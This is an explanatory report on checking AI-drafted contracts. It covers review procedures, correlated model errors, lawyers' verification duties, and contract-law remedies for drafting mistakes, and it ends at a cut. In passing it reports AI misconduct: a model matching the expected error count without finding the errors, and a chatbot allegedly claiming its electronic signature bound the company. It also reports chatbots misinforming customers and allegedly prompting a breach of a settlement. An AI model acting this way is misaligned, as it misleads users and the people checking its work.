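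These trials mostly measured the speed and quality of finished work. A signer would learn more from an experiment that planted errors in an AI draft and counted how many the reviewers caught. *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, the registration of a January 2026 trial with HR and finance staff, describes a similar experiment. Each participant reviews five documents containing planted errors. Some are told that a human employee they supervise wrote the drafts, and others that "ALEX-3, an AI employee" did. The drafts are identical, so any difference in the errors caught comes from what reviewers believe about the author.

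A registration describes a planned study, so it doesn't show which group checked more carefully. Budgets and job descriptions are also easier to check than contracts, because a reviewer can spot a wrong total without knowing what the signer wants. The nearest result for legal reviewers is the Catala test, in which most of the law students who were ready to certify the code had missed its one error. The test used computer code and a tiny sample, but contract reviewers could feel just as ready to approve a faulty draft.

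### When a human in the loop adds detection

Companies and regulators often present "a human in the loop", a person who must approve the AI's output, as the safeguard against AI errors. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses automation bias by requiring human oversight. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and an ordinary contract-drafting tool probably isn't one. Knowing about the bias also gives little protection against it, as the Sullivan & Cromwell motion shows.

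People with formal authority to refuse often approve faulty documents. When the defendant in a debt case doesn't respond, the court can grant the creditor a default judgment, normally after checking the papers. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 100 debt cases in which a California court had granted one. In 37 cases, the papers contained errors that needed correcting before judgment. Four cases had inconsistencies that called for a lower judgment, and four had major defects.

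The audit covered court papers, not contracts, but the conditions are similar. The courts are overloaded, the papers look routine, and the person who would object is absent.

Approval of this kind is rubber-stamping, formal approval without a check that could have led to refusal. Whether a human reviewer does better depends on three things, which multiply:

> share of faults fixed = share read closely × share recognised × share acted on

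Suppose a lawyer closely reads the clauses that contain half of a draft's faults, recognises 60% of those faults, and insists on changing 80% of the ones they recognise. The review then fixes 24% of the faults (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8). The numbers are invented, but they show how a conscientious person can leave about three-quarters of the faults in place. If any of the three shares is zero, the review fixes none of them.

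AI can improve a reader's attention and understanding. Highlighting may lead a tired reader to a clause they would have skipped, and a model can explain why a waiver of consequential damages matters. AI does less to change the reader's incentives, because a manager whose commission depends on closing the deal this month can ignore a correct warning.

People add the most to a review when they know something the model doesn't, such as the small firm's promise to its largest customer about deleting data. An owner who has only ten minutes, the same text as the model and less legal knowledge will probably find very little, but the owner's signature binds the firm anyway.

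## Review procedures that require real checking

If reviewers can approve a contract without opening it, someone eventually will. Each step described here therefore requires the reviewer to produce something they can get only from the document, such as a clause number or a list of changes. The times are rough guesses for a 40-clause software contract.

Researchers have tested only part of this procedure. The evidence for adding a second reviewer is fairly good, although it comes from code, research papers and quizzes more than from contracts. No published trial seems to show that the intent list, the template, the mapping or the signer's explanation reduces faults in signed contracts, so the case for them rests on reasoning alone. The final redline hardly needs a trial, because a text-comparison program will mark the differences.

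### The order of the steps

The intent list comes before anyone generates a draft. Otherwise the draft's figures may influence the list, and the list may just describe the draft. The later steps need the list to show that a carve-out is missing, though the list finds no faults by itself. It takes about half an hour, most of it spent deciding what the firm would give up. Godin (2026), in *Have your AI call my AI*, suggests that the two sides should describe their agreement in plain English together and then have their AIs write the contract. That would also reveal any disagreement while it is still easy to settle.

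The next step is to compare the draft with a trusted template, ideally one that a customer's lawyer wrote. A good template includes terms that other customers' lawyers thought of and the owner's list may lack, such as a duty to report a data breach within days, so this step mainly catches omissions and slant. If the model adapted that same template, reading the differences takes about an hour. If it wrote the contract from scratch, the owner has to compare the two documents subject by subject, which could take three hours. The comparison won't reveal a gap in the template itself.

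The owner then maps the list to the contract, looking for the clauses that deliver each item and for any that could undo it. For a draft with several of the faults described earlier, the map might look like this:

| Item on the list | What delivers it | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability for data breaches | Clause 8.2, definition of "Data Breach" | Waiver in clause 8.3, transfer to a company with no money |
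| Exit on 60 days' notice | Exit clause | The words "during the Initial Term" |
| No automatic renewal | Nothing | Renewal clause |
| No reuse of data | Ban on reuse by the vendor | Definition of "Affiliate", silence on subcontractors |

Mapping each clause back to the list takes longer because most of the 40 clauses match none of its four items, and the owner has to decide whether each of these is routine, a concession or unwanted. At two minutes a clause, that is 80 minutes of dull work. But it forces someone to look at all the boilerplate, so it is the best chance of catching a term nobody asked for, whether it got there by accident or someone planted it.

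A language model can prepare the map, but a person should open every clause it cites. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes a test in which researchers put deliberate errors into a table of facts from published sources and asked a model to check it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed swaps of whole rows and columns, and it cited page numbers in support of the wrong entries. Newer models probably do better, but a person still needs to check their citations.

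After the mapping, a person and a model from another provider each check the draft for faults. They may catch wrong cross-references, shifting definitions and clauses that cause harm only in combination. Running the model costs little, but a lawyer might need three hours. Both should be told which side the signer is on, but neither should be shown the other's comments until both have finished. Confidentiality can add to the cost of this step. Under the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that may pose a material risk to that information.

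After the parties correct the draft, the signer explains the deal to someone else using only the contract. The listener names an event, and the signer works out who pays and points to the clause. This resembles a scenario test, except that the signer does the reasoning instead of a model. An owner who answers "The vendor covers everything, under clause 8.2" has found the carve-out, and the listener can ask about clause 8.3. The listener should also ask about a few events that aren't on the intent list, because the owner could recite the list from memory.

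Having the signer explain the contract takes about half an hour and reveals false beliefs about it, even when the drafting is perfect. A signer who can't explain the contract isn't ready to sign it, however many people have approved it. Godin proposes attaching each AI's interpretation to the contract, but an attachment that disagreed with the clauses would create a new dispute. The two sides would be safer exchanging their interpretations before signing and rewriting any clause on which they differ.

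Finally, someone compares the signing copy with the last version both sides agreed to. They should use an ordinary comparison program on the complete files, including attachments, because a word processor's tracked changes show only the edits made while tracking was on, and a language model might leave some changes out of its list. The comparison catches late insertions by the other side as well as accidents, such as a model dropping "or its subcontractors" while tidying the final text. It takes about 15 minutes, and somebody must be able to explain every change.

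### Why the reviewers should differ

A second reviewer helps only by finding faults that the first one missed. Let p be the chance that each reviewer misses a given fault, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same faults. Then

> chance that both miss a fault = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 4% of faults. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%. If the correlation is 1, both miss 20%, and the second review catches nothing the first missed.

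A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for leading language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted ones. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of questions, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. If two reviewers each missed 20% of a contract's faults and their errors had the same correlation, both would miss about 13% of the faults.

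Other tests have also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found that when two models both got a question about Colombian law wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

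Adding more models doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

> effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

where k is the number of models. At that correlation, even a thousand models would be worth fewer than 2.6 votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. Kohli's figure for human annotators was higher, between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, which is one reason to make the other reviewer a person.

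These studies used quizzes and simple judgments. Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) comes closest to testing a contract review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors (43%). One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (57%).

Some of that gain came from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, since it found 64 errors by itself. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance. The scoring may also have favoured the mixed pair, because a program matched the reviews to a Korean answer key by keywords and Claude had written many of its reviews in English. On the tutorials, though, GPT-5.4 and both Gemini models scored higher than Claude did on its own work, and a contract is more like a tutorial than like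 code.

It is less clear whether the second model should come from another company. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Google models, so changing companies hardly reduced shared errors. A better reason to change is that a second model from the same company may have the same hidden instructions.

Pairing a leading model with a weaker one may catch more faults than pairing two leading models. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. At that correlation, if the leading model misses 20% of faults and the small one misses 40%, both would miss about 9%, compared with 13% for two leading models. But nobody has tested whether the correlation is that low for faults in contracts.

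A human reviewer will probably differ from a model more than a second model would. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human and AI reviewers of research papers mostly commented on different paragraphs. Some of their comments may have been worthless, so this doesn't prove that the two together found more real errors. But it suggests that a lawyer who reads the contract before seeing the model's list of problems will contribute more than one who only works through the list.

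The owner should check every serious warning, even if only one reviewer raised it, rather than settle disagreements by a vote. In Manrique and colleagues' test, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models was right. If one reviewer out of three notices that clause 8.3 cancels the carve-out, a vote would discard that warning.

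The second model should report faults and leave the rewriting to someone else, because its edits can introduce errors and a signer can't run a contract to check for them. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested programs that one model wrote and another could edit. When GPT-5.5 edited Claude Opus 4.7's work, it fixed 3 failing programs and broke 13 that had worked. With the roles reversed, Claude fixed 26 and broke 5, so the result depends on which model is stronger.

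### Measuring whether a review works

A company can measure what share of faults its reviewers catch by planting faults in a contract and counting how many they find. The test should use copies of an old contract, so that nobody signs one with a planted fault, and should include some copies without planted faults to measure false alarms.

The faults should be the kind that cost money and that a careful reader can find. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) offers a useful method, though for research papers. The researchers changed a figure or reversed a statement in one place and left the supporting text elsewhere intact. In the software contract, the tester could change the notice period to 90 days in the exit clause and leave it at 60 days in the summary of terms. Other faults, such as a deleted carve-out, should not contradict anything left in the contract.

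Nobody should tell the reviewers how many faults to expect. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number of errors rose from 0.58 to 0.99 when the researchers told it the number. Its score for describing the right errors stayed at about 0.20. It had filled the quota without finding more of the errors. (Claude Sonnet 4.6 did improve on both scores.)

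Ten planted faults are too few for a precise result. If reviewers find eight, their true detection rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If they find 40 of 50 across several contracts, the range narrows to 66% to 90%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, so the result may overstate how well reviewers find real faults. A low score is more informative, because a team that misses half the planted faults is unlikely to do better on real ones.

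The other method needs no planted faults and works on the contract that the company is about to sign. Suppose a lawyer finds 12 faults, a model finds 10, and 8 of them are the same. The model found 8 of the lawyer's 12, so its recall is about two-thirds. If its 10 faults are two-thirds of the total, there are about 15:

> estimated total = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together, the two lists contain 14 different faults, so about one has yet to be found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next.

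The estimate assumes that the lawyer and the model miss faults independently. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, sometimes by a lot. Suppose a contract has 100 faults and two reviewers each find 80, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. Both find 72 of the same faults, and both miss 12. The formula gives 80 × 80 / 72, or about 89 faults in total. Since the reviewers have found 88 different faults, they would conclude that one is left.

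This happened in Song's data. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found, so together they found 85. The formula estimates a total of 102 errors, which would leave 17 missed. In fact, 150 errors had been planted, and neither model found 65 of them.

False alarms instead raise the estimate, so the owner should count only confirmed faults. The estimate is also unstable when the numbers are small. In the first example, an overlap of seven instead of eight would raise the estimated number of unseen faults from one to two. The method is therefore most useful as a warning. If the two lists hardly overlap, many faults probably remain and the contract needs another reading, but heavy overlap may only mean that the reviewers think alike.

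### Too many warnings

Two thorough reviewers can easily produce 40 warnings about a contract. Checking them at five minutes each takes more than three hours, and most may be harmless. In Song's experiment, about seven in ten of GPT-5.4's warnings matched no planted error, although some of those may have pointed to real defects.

An owner who has dismissed ten warnings in a row will reasonably expect the eleventh to be wrong. They spend less time on each one and eventually dismiss a warning about a real fault after reading half a sentence. Hospital staff have the same trouble with monitors that beep all day. Nobody seems to have measured the effect in contract review, but it is a good reason to put warnings about expensive faults first, while the owner is still paying attention.

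The model's own labels are a poor way to sort them. In Song's experiment, the models from other companies rated 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but they gave the same ratings to 55% of their false alarms. It is better to ask how much the firm would lose if the warning were right, and how likely that loss is. With invented probabilities, some warnings about the software contract might rank like this:

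| Warning | Possible loss | Chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year renewal with no exit | $240,000 | 20% | $48,000 |
| No carve-out for data breaches | $380,000 | 5% | $19,000 |
| 90 days' notice instead of 60 | $10,000 | 50% | $5,000 |
| "Fee" in one clause, "Fees" in another | Almost nothing | | Almost nothing |

The renewal has the highest expected loss, so it comes first. But if a loss of $380,000 would bankrupt the firm, the owner should start with the carve-out, because expected loss understates the harm of bankruptcy. The owner can also ask the model to describe, for each warning, an event in which the firm loses money. Warnings without such an event can go to the bottom of the list.

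Sorting also makes better use of a lawyer's time. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the errors that remain when someone checks only some of an AI system's answers, and it works for clauses too. If f is the share of all clauses that are faulty, r the share of the faulty clauses that the lawyer checks, and b the share of all clauses that the lawyer checks, then

> faulty share of the unchecked clauses = f(1 − r) / (1 − b)

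Suppose 4 of the 40 clauses are faulty and the firm can afford to have a lawyer check 10. If the firm picks the 10 at random, they will include one faulty clause on average, leaving three among the other 30, the same 10% rate as before. If the firm uses the sorted warnings to pick the 10 and they include three of the four faulty clauses, only one of the other 30, or 3.3%, will be faulty. This assumes that the lawyer recognises a faulty clause on reading it.

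### A short version and a full one

A person without a lawyer can do the most useful parts in an evening:

1. Write the intent list before generating or opening a draft.
2. Have the model adapt a published template written for the signer's side, and read the redline.
3. Give the result to a different model in a new conversation, ask which clauses could cost the signer the most, and read each clause it cites.
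4. Explain the document to a friend, pointing to the clause for each item on the list and for the worst event either of them can think of.
5. Compare the signing copy with the version from step 4.

This procedure leaves out the clause-by-clause mapping, so an unwanted term in the boilerplate could go unnoticed. If the worst event would cost more than the person could bear, it is probably worth paying a lawyer to spend an hour on the clauses that govern it.

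A company should do all the steps and divide them so that nobody checks their own work. The manager who wants the software writes the intent list, a colleague who earns nothing from the purchase does the mapping, and the person who signs gives the explanation. If this takes eight hours of staff time at $100 an hour and three hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour, the review costs $2,000, less than 1% of the contract price. It would pay for itself if it prevented one uncovered data-breach loss of $380,000 in every 190 contracts.

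The company can use the short version for smaller contracts, but price alone is a bad test of which contracts are small. A $500-a-month tool that holds all the company's customer data could cause the same $500,000 leak.

The company should also record how often each reviewer asks for a change or refuses to approve. Someone who has passed 200 contracts without an objection may have received 200 excellent drafts, or may be approving them without checking. Planting faults in a few drafts would show which is true. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans, partly to keep screeners alert.

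### Professional rules on checking AI work

Lawyers already have a duty to check AI output. According to the State Bar of Michigan, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, calls for lawyers to take "reasonable steps" to verify AI-generated work before relying on it or sharing it. Several states have since issued guidance or rules. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* states that AI creates no new ethical duties and that lawyers remain fully responsible for work they do with AI.

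Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*, reports that California's governor has signed Senate Bill 574, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI and requires them to take reasonable steps to verify the accuracy of its output and to correct errors in the material they use. The law covers all of a lawyer's AI-assisted work, so it should apply to contracts as well as court papers.

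The state bar is also amending its professional conduct rules and has had trouble deciding how much checking to require. The first proposal, quoted in LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), would have required lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" they use for a client. Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* objects that lawyers using agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, would struggle to meet such duties without giving up the time the agents save.

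The revised version in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for professional judgment about all aspects of using AI, but keeps a firm duty to verify only for the legal authorities a lawyer cites. Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment*, supports the revision but wants it to state that checking should be proportionate to risk. That is sensible for contracts, where one clause can matter more than all the others together, as long as lawyers don't use "low risk" as an excuse to skip the boilerplate.

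Much of the other rule-making concerns court filings. A New York court rule in force since June 2026 requires lawyers to make sure their papers contain no fabricated material, though the New York State Bar Association suggests that litigators consider taking similar care with their other work. Florida now treats a lawyer's signature on a pleading as a statement that the lawyer has verified the authorities in it, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*. The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) addresses what lawyers should do when their opponents haven't checked a filing. But contracts seldom cite authorities, so a lawyer could verify every citation in the file and still not notice that clause 8.2 is missing.

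Newer guidance covers more than citations. Under California's 2026 guidance, competence requires more than removing fabricated material, and an AI system needs more supervision the more it does on its own. Lawyers may charge for time spent reviewing its output, so those who bill by the hour don't lose money by checking it. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, includes separate guidelines on verifying AI-assisted work and on agents. In early December, Robert reported in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (2026) that a proposed Florida opinion would bar agents from negotiating claims and from any task that calls for a lawyer's own judgment.

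The "reasonable steps" standard lets the lawyer choose how to review a draft. A lawyer who skims an AI draft for an hour and one who maps every clause could both claim to have met it, and the client would see the same clean document from each. A client who wants every clause mapped can ask for that when hiring the lawyer, and ask to see the completed map along with the contract. These rules bind only lawyers, so they don't protect an owner who drafts a contract with a chatbot and signs it without a lawyer.

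## What the law does when the document and the signer's belief differ

Suppose the owner signs the software contract without noticing that clause 8.2 is missing. In month 8, hackers steal the firm's data because the vendor neglected its security, and the vendor offers $120,000 towards a loss of $500,000. The signature binds the firm even though the owner misread the contract, so the firm can recover the other $380,000 only if the facts fit one of a few exceptions.

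Several of these exceptions let a court cancel the contract. Cancelling would do little for the firm, because it would also end the vendor's promise to protect the data. The firm needs a court to correct the wording, which American lawyers call reformation and English lawyers call rectification, and then enforce the corrected contract.

### Mistakes about the deal or the document

A court can cancel a contract if both sides were wrong about a basic assumption behind it, the mistake greatly changed the bargain, and the party that wants to cancel had not accepted the risk of a mistake. In the classic American case, Sherwood v. Walker (1887), a Michigan cattle breeder agreed to sell a cow for about $80 because both sides believed she was barren. She was pregnant and worth at least $750, and the court let the breeder call off the sale. The firm can't make this argument, even if both sides believed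 that the vendor's security was good, because the liability cap already settles who bears the loss if it isn't.

Both sides can also be wrong about what the document says. In FSHC Group Holdings v GLAS Trust (2019), the parent company of a British care-home group had to give its lenders a security document that was missing from an earlier deal. The deeds it signed provided the security but also added heavy obligations that neither side had intended. The English Court of Appeal upheld an order correcting the deeds. Its test was whether the parties shared an actual intention when they signed, had shown it to each other, and had mistakenly failed to record it. American courts apply much the same test and normally require "clear and convincing" evidence, which is more than showing that something is probably true.

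If the vendor's sales manager had emailed "data breaches stay uncapped, as agreed" and a model then dropped clause 8.2 while tidying the final text, the firm would have a strong case to have a court restore the clause. It would not have that case if the carve-out appeared only in the owner's intent list and prompt, because the vendor would never have shared that intention.

If only the owner was mistaken, the outcome depends largely on what the vendor knew. In Thomas Bates and Son v Wyndham's (Lingerie) (1981), a landlord drafted a lease with periodic rent reviews but left out the clause sending disagreements about the new rent to an arbitrator. The English Court of Appeal added the missing clause because the landlord wrongly believed it was there, the tenant's managing director knew it had been left out by mistake and said nothing, and the mistake benefited the tenant.

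The same reasoning could restore the carve-out if earlier drafts contained clause 8.2 and the vendor's lawyer noticed that it was missing. A vendor that never knew the owner wanted the carve-out has done nothing wrong. Sending the vendor the intent list before signing would therefore help the firm later, because the vendor could no longer claim it didn't know what the owner wanted.

It is less clear what a company "knows" when its software does the reading. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading software to complete sales at about 250 times the market rate. Most of the judges in Singapore's highest court asked what the programmer had known or believed, and they rejected the argument from mistake because he had not known of any mistake. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it gives less guidance if the vendor's language model flags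 the missing carve-out in a report that no employee opens.

### Deception and unfair terms

Fraud requires a false statement or a trick that led the signer to agree, and the signer must have been justified in relying on it. In Hand v. Dayton-Hudson (1985), a company offered a dismissed in-house lawyer a settlement if he gave up his claims against it. He retyped the release so that it looked the same but preserved some of his claims, a change similar to the planted clauses described earlier. The company signed without noticing, and the court restored the original terms. A vendor that deleted clause 8.2 and sent the result as "the agreed version" would be in a similar position to the lawyer, but a vendor whose draft never contained the clause normally has no duty to point that out.

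A false statement can also be careless rather than fraudulent, and software can make one. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports that a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages to a man whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The firm could make a similar argument against the vendor if the vendor's free drafting assistant told the owner that liability for data breaches was unlimited, but not if an unrelated chatbot did.

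American courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract. Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture (1965) concerned a store that sold goods on credit under a clause keeping a balance due on every item until the customer had paid for all of them. A customer who missed one payment could lose years of purchases. The appeals court described unconscionability as a lack of meaningful choice combined with terms that unreasonably favour the other side. A business that signed a software contract with a common type of cap, and could have bought elsewhere, is unlikely to meet that test.

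Consumers in the EU have stronger protection. Under the Unfair Terms Directive of 1993, a term that a business did not negotiate individually with a consumer is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. In Aziz v Catalunyacaixa (2013), a Spanish mortgage case, the EU's Court of Justice told national judges to compare the term with the law that would apply without it, and to ask whether a business dealing fairly could have expected the consumer to accept the term in a negotiation.

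A consumer might well defeat the $120,000 cap this way, but the directive doesn't protect a company. It may not protect a consumer whose own chatbot wrote the contract either, since the business could reply that the consumer chose the terms. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has protected businesses against certain terms about data that another business imposes on them, including limits on liability for gross negligence. However, a term generally counts as imposed only if the other business tried to negotiate it and failed, and an owner who didn't notice that the carve-out was missing won't have tried.

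### When prompts and chat logs count

The parol evidence rule limits the use of earlier negotiations as evidence. Courts generally still admit outside evidence when someone alleges fraud or asks them to correct a document, because that person has to show what really happened.

The rule matters more when the parties disagree only about meaning. Clause 8.1 caps the vendor's "total liability", and without clause 8.2 that wording is clear. A court would probably enforce it without looking at the owner's prompt. If the carve-out were there but cited the wrong clause, the court would have more reason to look at outside evidence.

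Wang works through four situations under Australian law, which differ in who saw the prompts:

| Who saw the prompts | Can they explain unclear wording? | Can they help correct a shared mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| One side only | No | Yes |
| Both sides, with lawyers | Possibly | Yes |
| Both sides, without lawyers | Possibly | Yes |
| Both sides, who attached them to the contract | Yes | Yes |

These are predictions, not rulings, and a private prompt still proves only what one side wanted.

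Agreed prompts could have legal effects of their own. Wang suggests that they might contain a collateral contract, which is a separate promise that one side makes in return for the other's signature. Such a promise wouldn't help the firm, because a collateral contract can't contradict the main one, and a promise of unlimited liability contradicts a cap. If the parties meant to be bound as soon as they settled the prompts, they might have a contract before the model generates the document. People who negotiate this way should state whether the prompts are binding.

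Wang thinks the parol evidence rule may weaken as more people generate contracts without lawyers, but calls a return to judging contracts by private intention a little far-fetched in Australia. Wang expects prompts to carry more weight in the United States because, in Wang's view, American law looks to what the parties subjectively intended. That view seems doubtful, since American courts also usually judge agreement by outward words and conduct.

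A chat log can also become evidence against the person who wrote it. The game company Krafton bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 and later removed its leaders. In March 2026, a Delaware judge found that Krafton had followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations in doing so, according to eDiscovery Today's *ChatGPT's Recommendations Key in Defendant's Strategy to Take Over Plaintiff Company* (2026). The judge reinstated the studio's chief executive, extended the period in which the sellers could earn a further payment, and left questions about damages for later. According to Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You*, the judge quoted the Krafton chief executive's conversations with the chatbot and matched its suggestions to what he then did.

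The logs in that case showed why a party broke a contract, not what the contract meant. But a log could also show what a signer knew. For example, if the owner had asked, "Does the cap cover data breaches?" and the model had answered yes, the vendor would use that exchange to argue that there was no mistake.

### Who counts as the drafter

When other methods of interpretation leave a term unclear, courts may read it against the party who drafted it, partly because that party could have written it more clearly. Lawyers call this rule *contra proferentem*. Precision Farming Dealer quotes the Indiana Supreme Court describing the rule in Thomas v. Valpo Motors (2025), a dispute over a car seller's warranties. The court reads a contract as a whole, enforces clear wording as written, and reads only ambiguous terms against the drafter.

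Janzen observes in *When AI Becomes a Drafter of Contracts* that a contract written by AI essentially has no drafter unless courts treat the person who typed the prompts as the drafter. He found no decision interpreting a contract drafted solely by AI, and there still seems to be none.

The most sensible approach is to treat whoever put the text forward as the drafter. The Restatement, an influential summary of American contract law, already applies the rule to the party who supplies the words. Someone who copies a clause from a book of forms supplies it without composing it, and a clause from a chatbot seems no different. Wang asks whether a party could escape the rule by producing a prompt that shows the model departed from its instructions. The party probably shouldn't be able to, because the other side saw the contract and not the prompt. The same reasoning applies to a client whose lawyer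 misunderstood an instruction.

Under this rule, if the small firm's owner generated the draft and sent it to the vendor, a court might read a carve-out with the wrong clause number against the firm, even though it was meant to benefit the firm. If the draft came from the vendor's own assistant and followed the vendor's standard terms, the firm could fairly argue that the vendor supplied the words. If the two sides wrote the prompts together, neither has a good claim to the rule's protection.

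The rule is also only a tiebreaker, and many contracts exclude it with a clause stating that both parties drafted the document. A model may well add such a clause because it is common boilerplate. Even where the rule applies, it would not help with a missing carve-out, since the remaining text is clear.

### Claims against the maker of the tool

A signer who can't change the contract may sue the company behind the software instead. Craddock v. OpenAI, filed in a federal court in California on July 7, 2026, is the closest case so far to the subject of AI-drafted contracts. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes the allegations of the plaintiff, who owns a bridal design business. No court has yet tested them.

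She says she bought a premium ChatGPT subscription in 2025 for business strategy and document drafting. The chatbot allegedly produced confidentiality agreements that were "incomplete, inconsistent, or insufficiently qualified", and she sent them to manufacturers. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's guidance made her believe her legal protection was materially stronger than it was. She says the agreements left her intellectual property vulnerable, and she alleges commercial risk, delay and harm to her business.

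The complaint also describes a conversation in July 2025 that lasted from midnight until 5 a.m. The plaintiff, who had begun to doubt the chatbot's honesty, asked it to sign contracts promising to tell the truth and keep her information confidential. It allegedly replied with an electronic signature and told her the signature was binding under federal law. She is suing for breach of that contract, and for misrepresentation, failure to warn and violations of consumer protection laws in California and Colorado.

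The contract claim looks weak. The federal statute on electronic signatures allows software to form a contract only if the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. It is much easier to argue that an airline authorised its website chatbot to answer customers' questions about the airline than that OpenAI authorised ChatGPT to sign contracts on its behalf.

The claims about the confidentiality agreements are more serious. Robin Feldman, a law professor quoted by Daily Journal, says the main question is whether AI models are more like libraries or like active advisers. A court would also consider whether the plaintiff used the product properly and whether the warnings were sufficient. A designer who is warned only that AI makes mistakes may not realize that a particular agreement lacks a protection she asked for. She would still have to prove that the defect caused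 a loss, which will be difficult if no manufacturer has misused her designs.

There seems to be no published ruling on the merits yet. A Chinese decision, which doesn't bind American courts, gives one indication of how a court might approach such a claim. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court found the provider of a general-purpose chatbot not liable for false information the chatbot had generated. The provider had used the industry's common methods of improving accuracy and had reminded users that answers might be wrong.

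The other party to a contract might also sue. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by the insurer Nippon Life, which alleges that ChatGPT led a woman to breach a settlement agreement. Nippon Life's claims include interference with a contract and practising law without a licence.

### Wills

A will raises harder problems because by the time it takes effect, the signer has died and can't be asked what they meant. There is also usually no opposing party to read it critically before it is signed. *The Risks of Using Artificial Intelligence to Draft Wills and Testamentary Devices*, from the law firm Cole Schotz, compares the rules in New Jersey and New York and reports that no jurisdiction has published a decision on an AI-drafted will.

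New York and New Jersey normally require a will to be in writing, signed by its maker and witnessed by at least two people. In New York, the maker must also tell the witnesses that the document is the maker's will, and the witnesses must sign within a single 30-day period. New Jersey accepts an unwitnessed will if the signature and the important parts are in the maker's handwriting, but this exception doesn't cover a signed printout from a chatbot.

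New York also requires a will to be signed at the end, and gives no effect to gifts that come after the signature. Suppose a model puts a final paragraph, "I leave the rest of my estate to my sister", below the signature line. The sister could lose that gift even though it is written in the document and the witnesses did everything right. Moving the signature line below the gift before anyone signs would avoid the problem.

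New Jersey courts are more forgiving than New York's. They can accept a will that breaks the formal rules if clear and convincing evidence shows that the person intended it as their will. They also look for the person's "probable intention" when they interpret it. In February 2026, an appeals court held in Matter of Estate of Canova that judges may correct a mistake in a will on clear and convincing proof. New York courts don't admit outside evidence to change clear wording. If a person asks for "my niece Danielle" but a model writes "my nephew Daniel", and both exist, the nephew may well inherit in New York, while in New Jersey the niece would have a chance of getting the will corrected.

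The prompts might supply some of the missing evidence. Cole Schotz's argument that AI can't ask clarifying questions is out of date, and a long conversation could record someone's wishes in more detail than a lawyer's notes. But the log doesn't prove who was typing. A son who stands to inherit could write the prompts himself or tell his mother what to write. A lawyer who met her alone could later testify about whether she understood her property and acted freely. If a relative challenges the will, that testimony may matter more than the wording.

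### Models as interpreters

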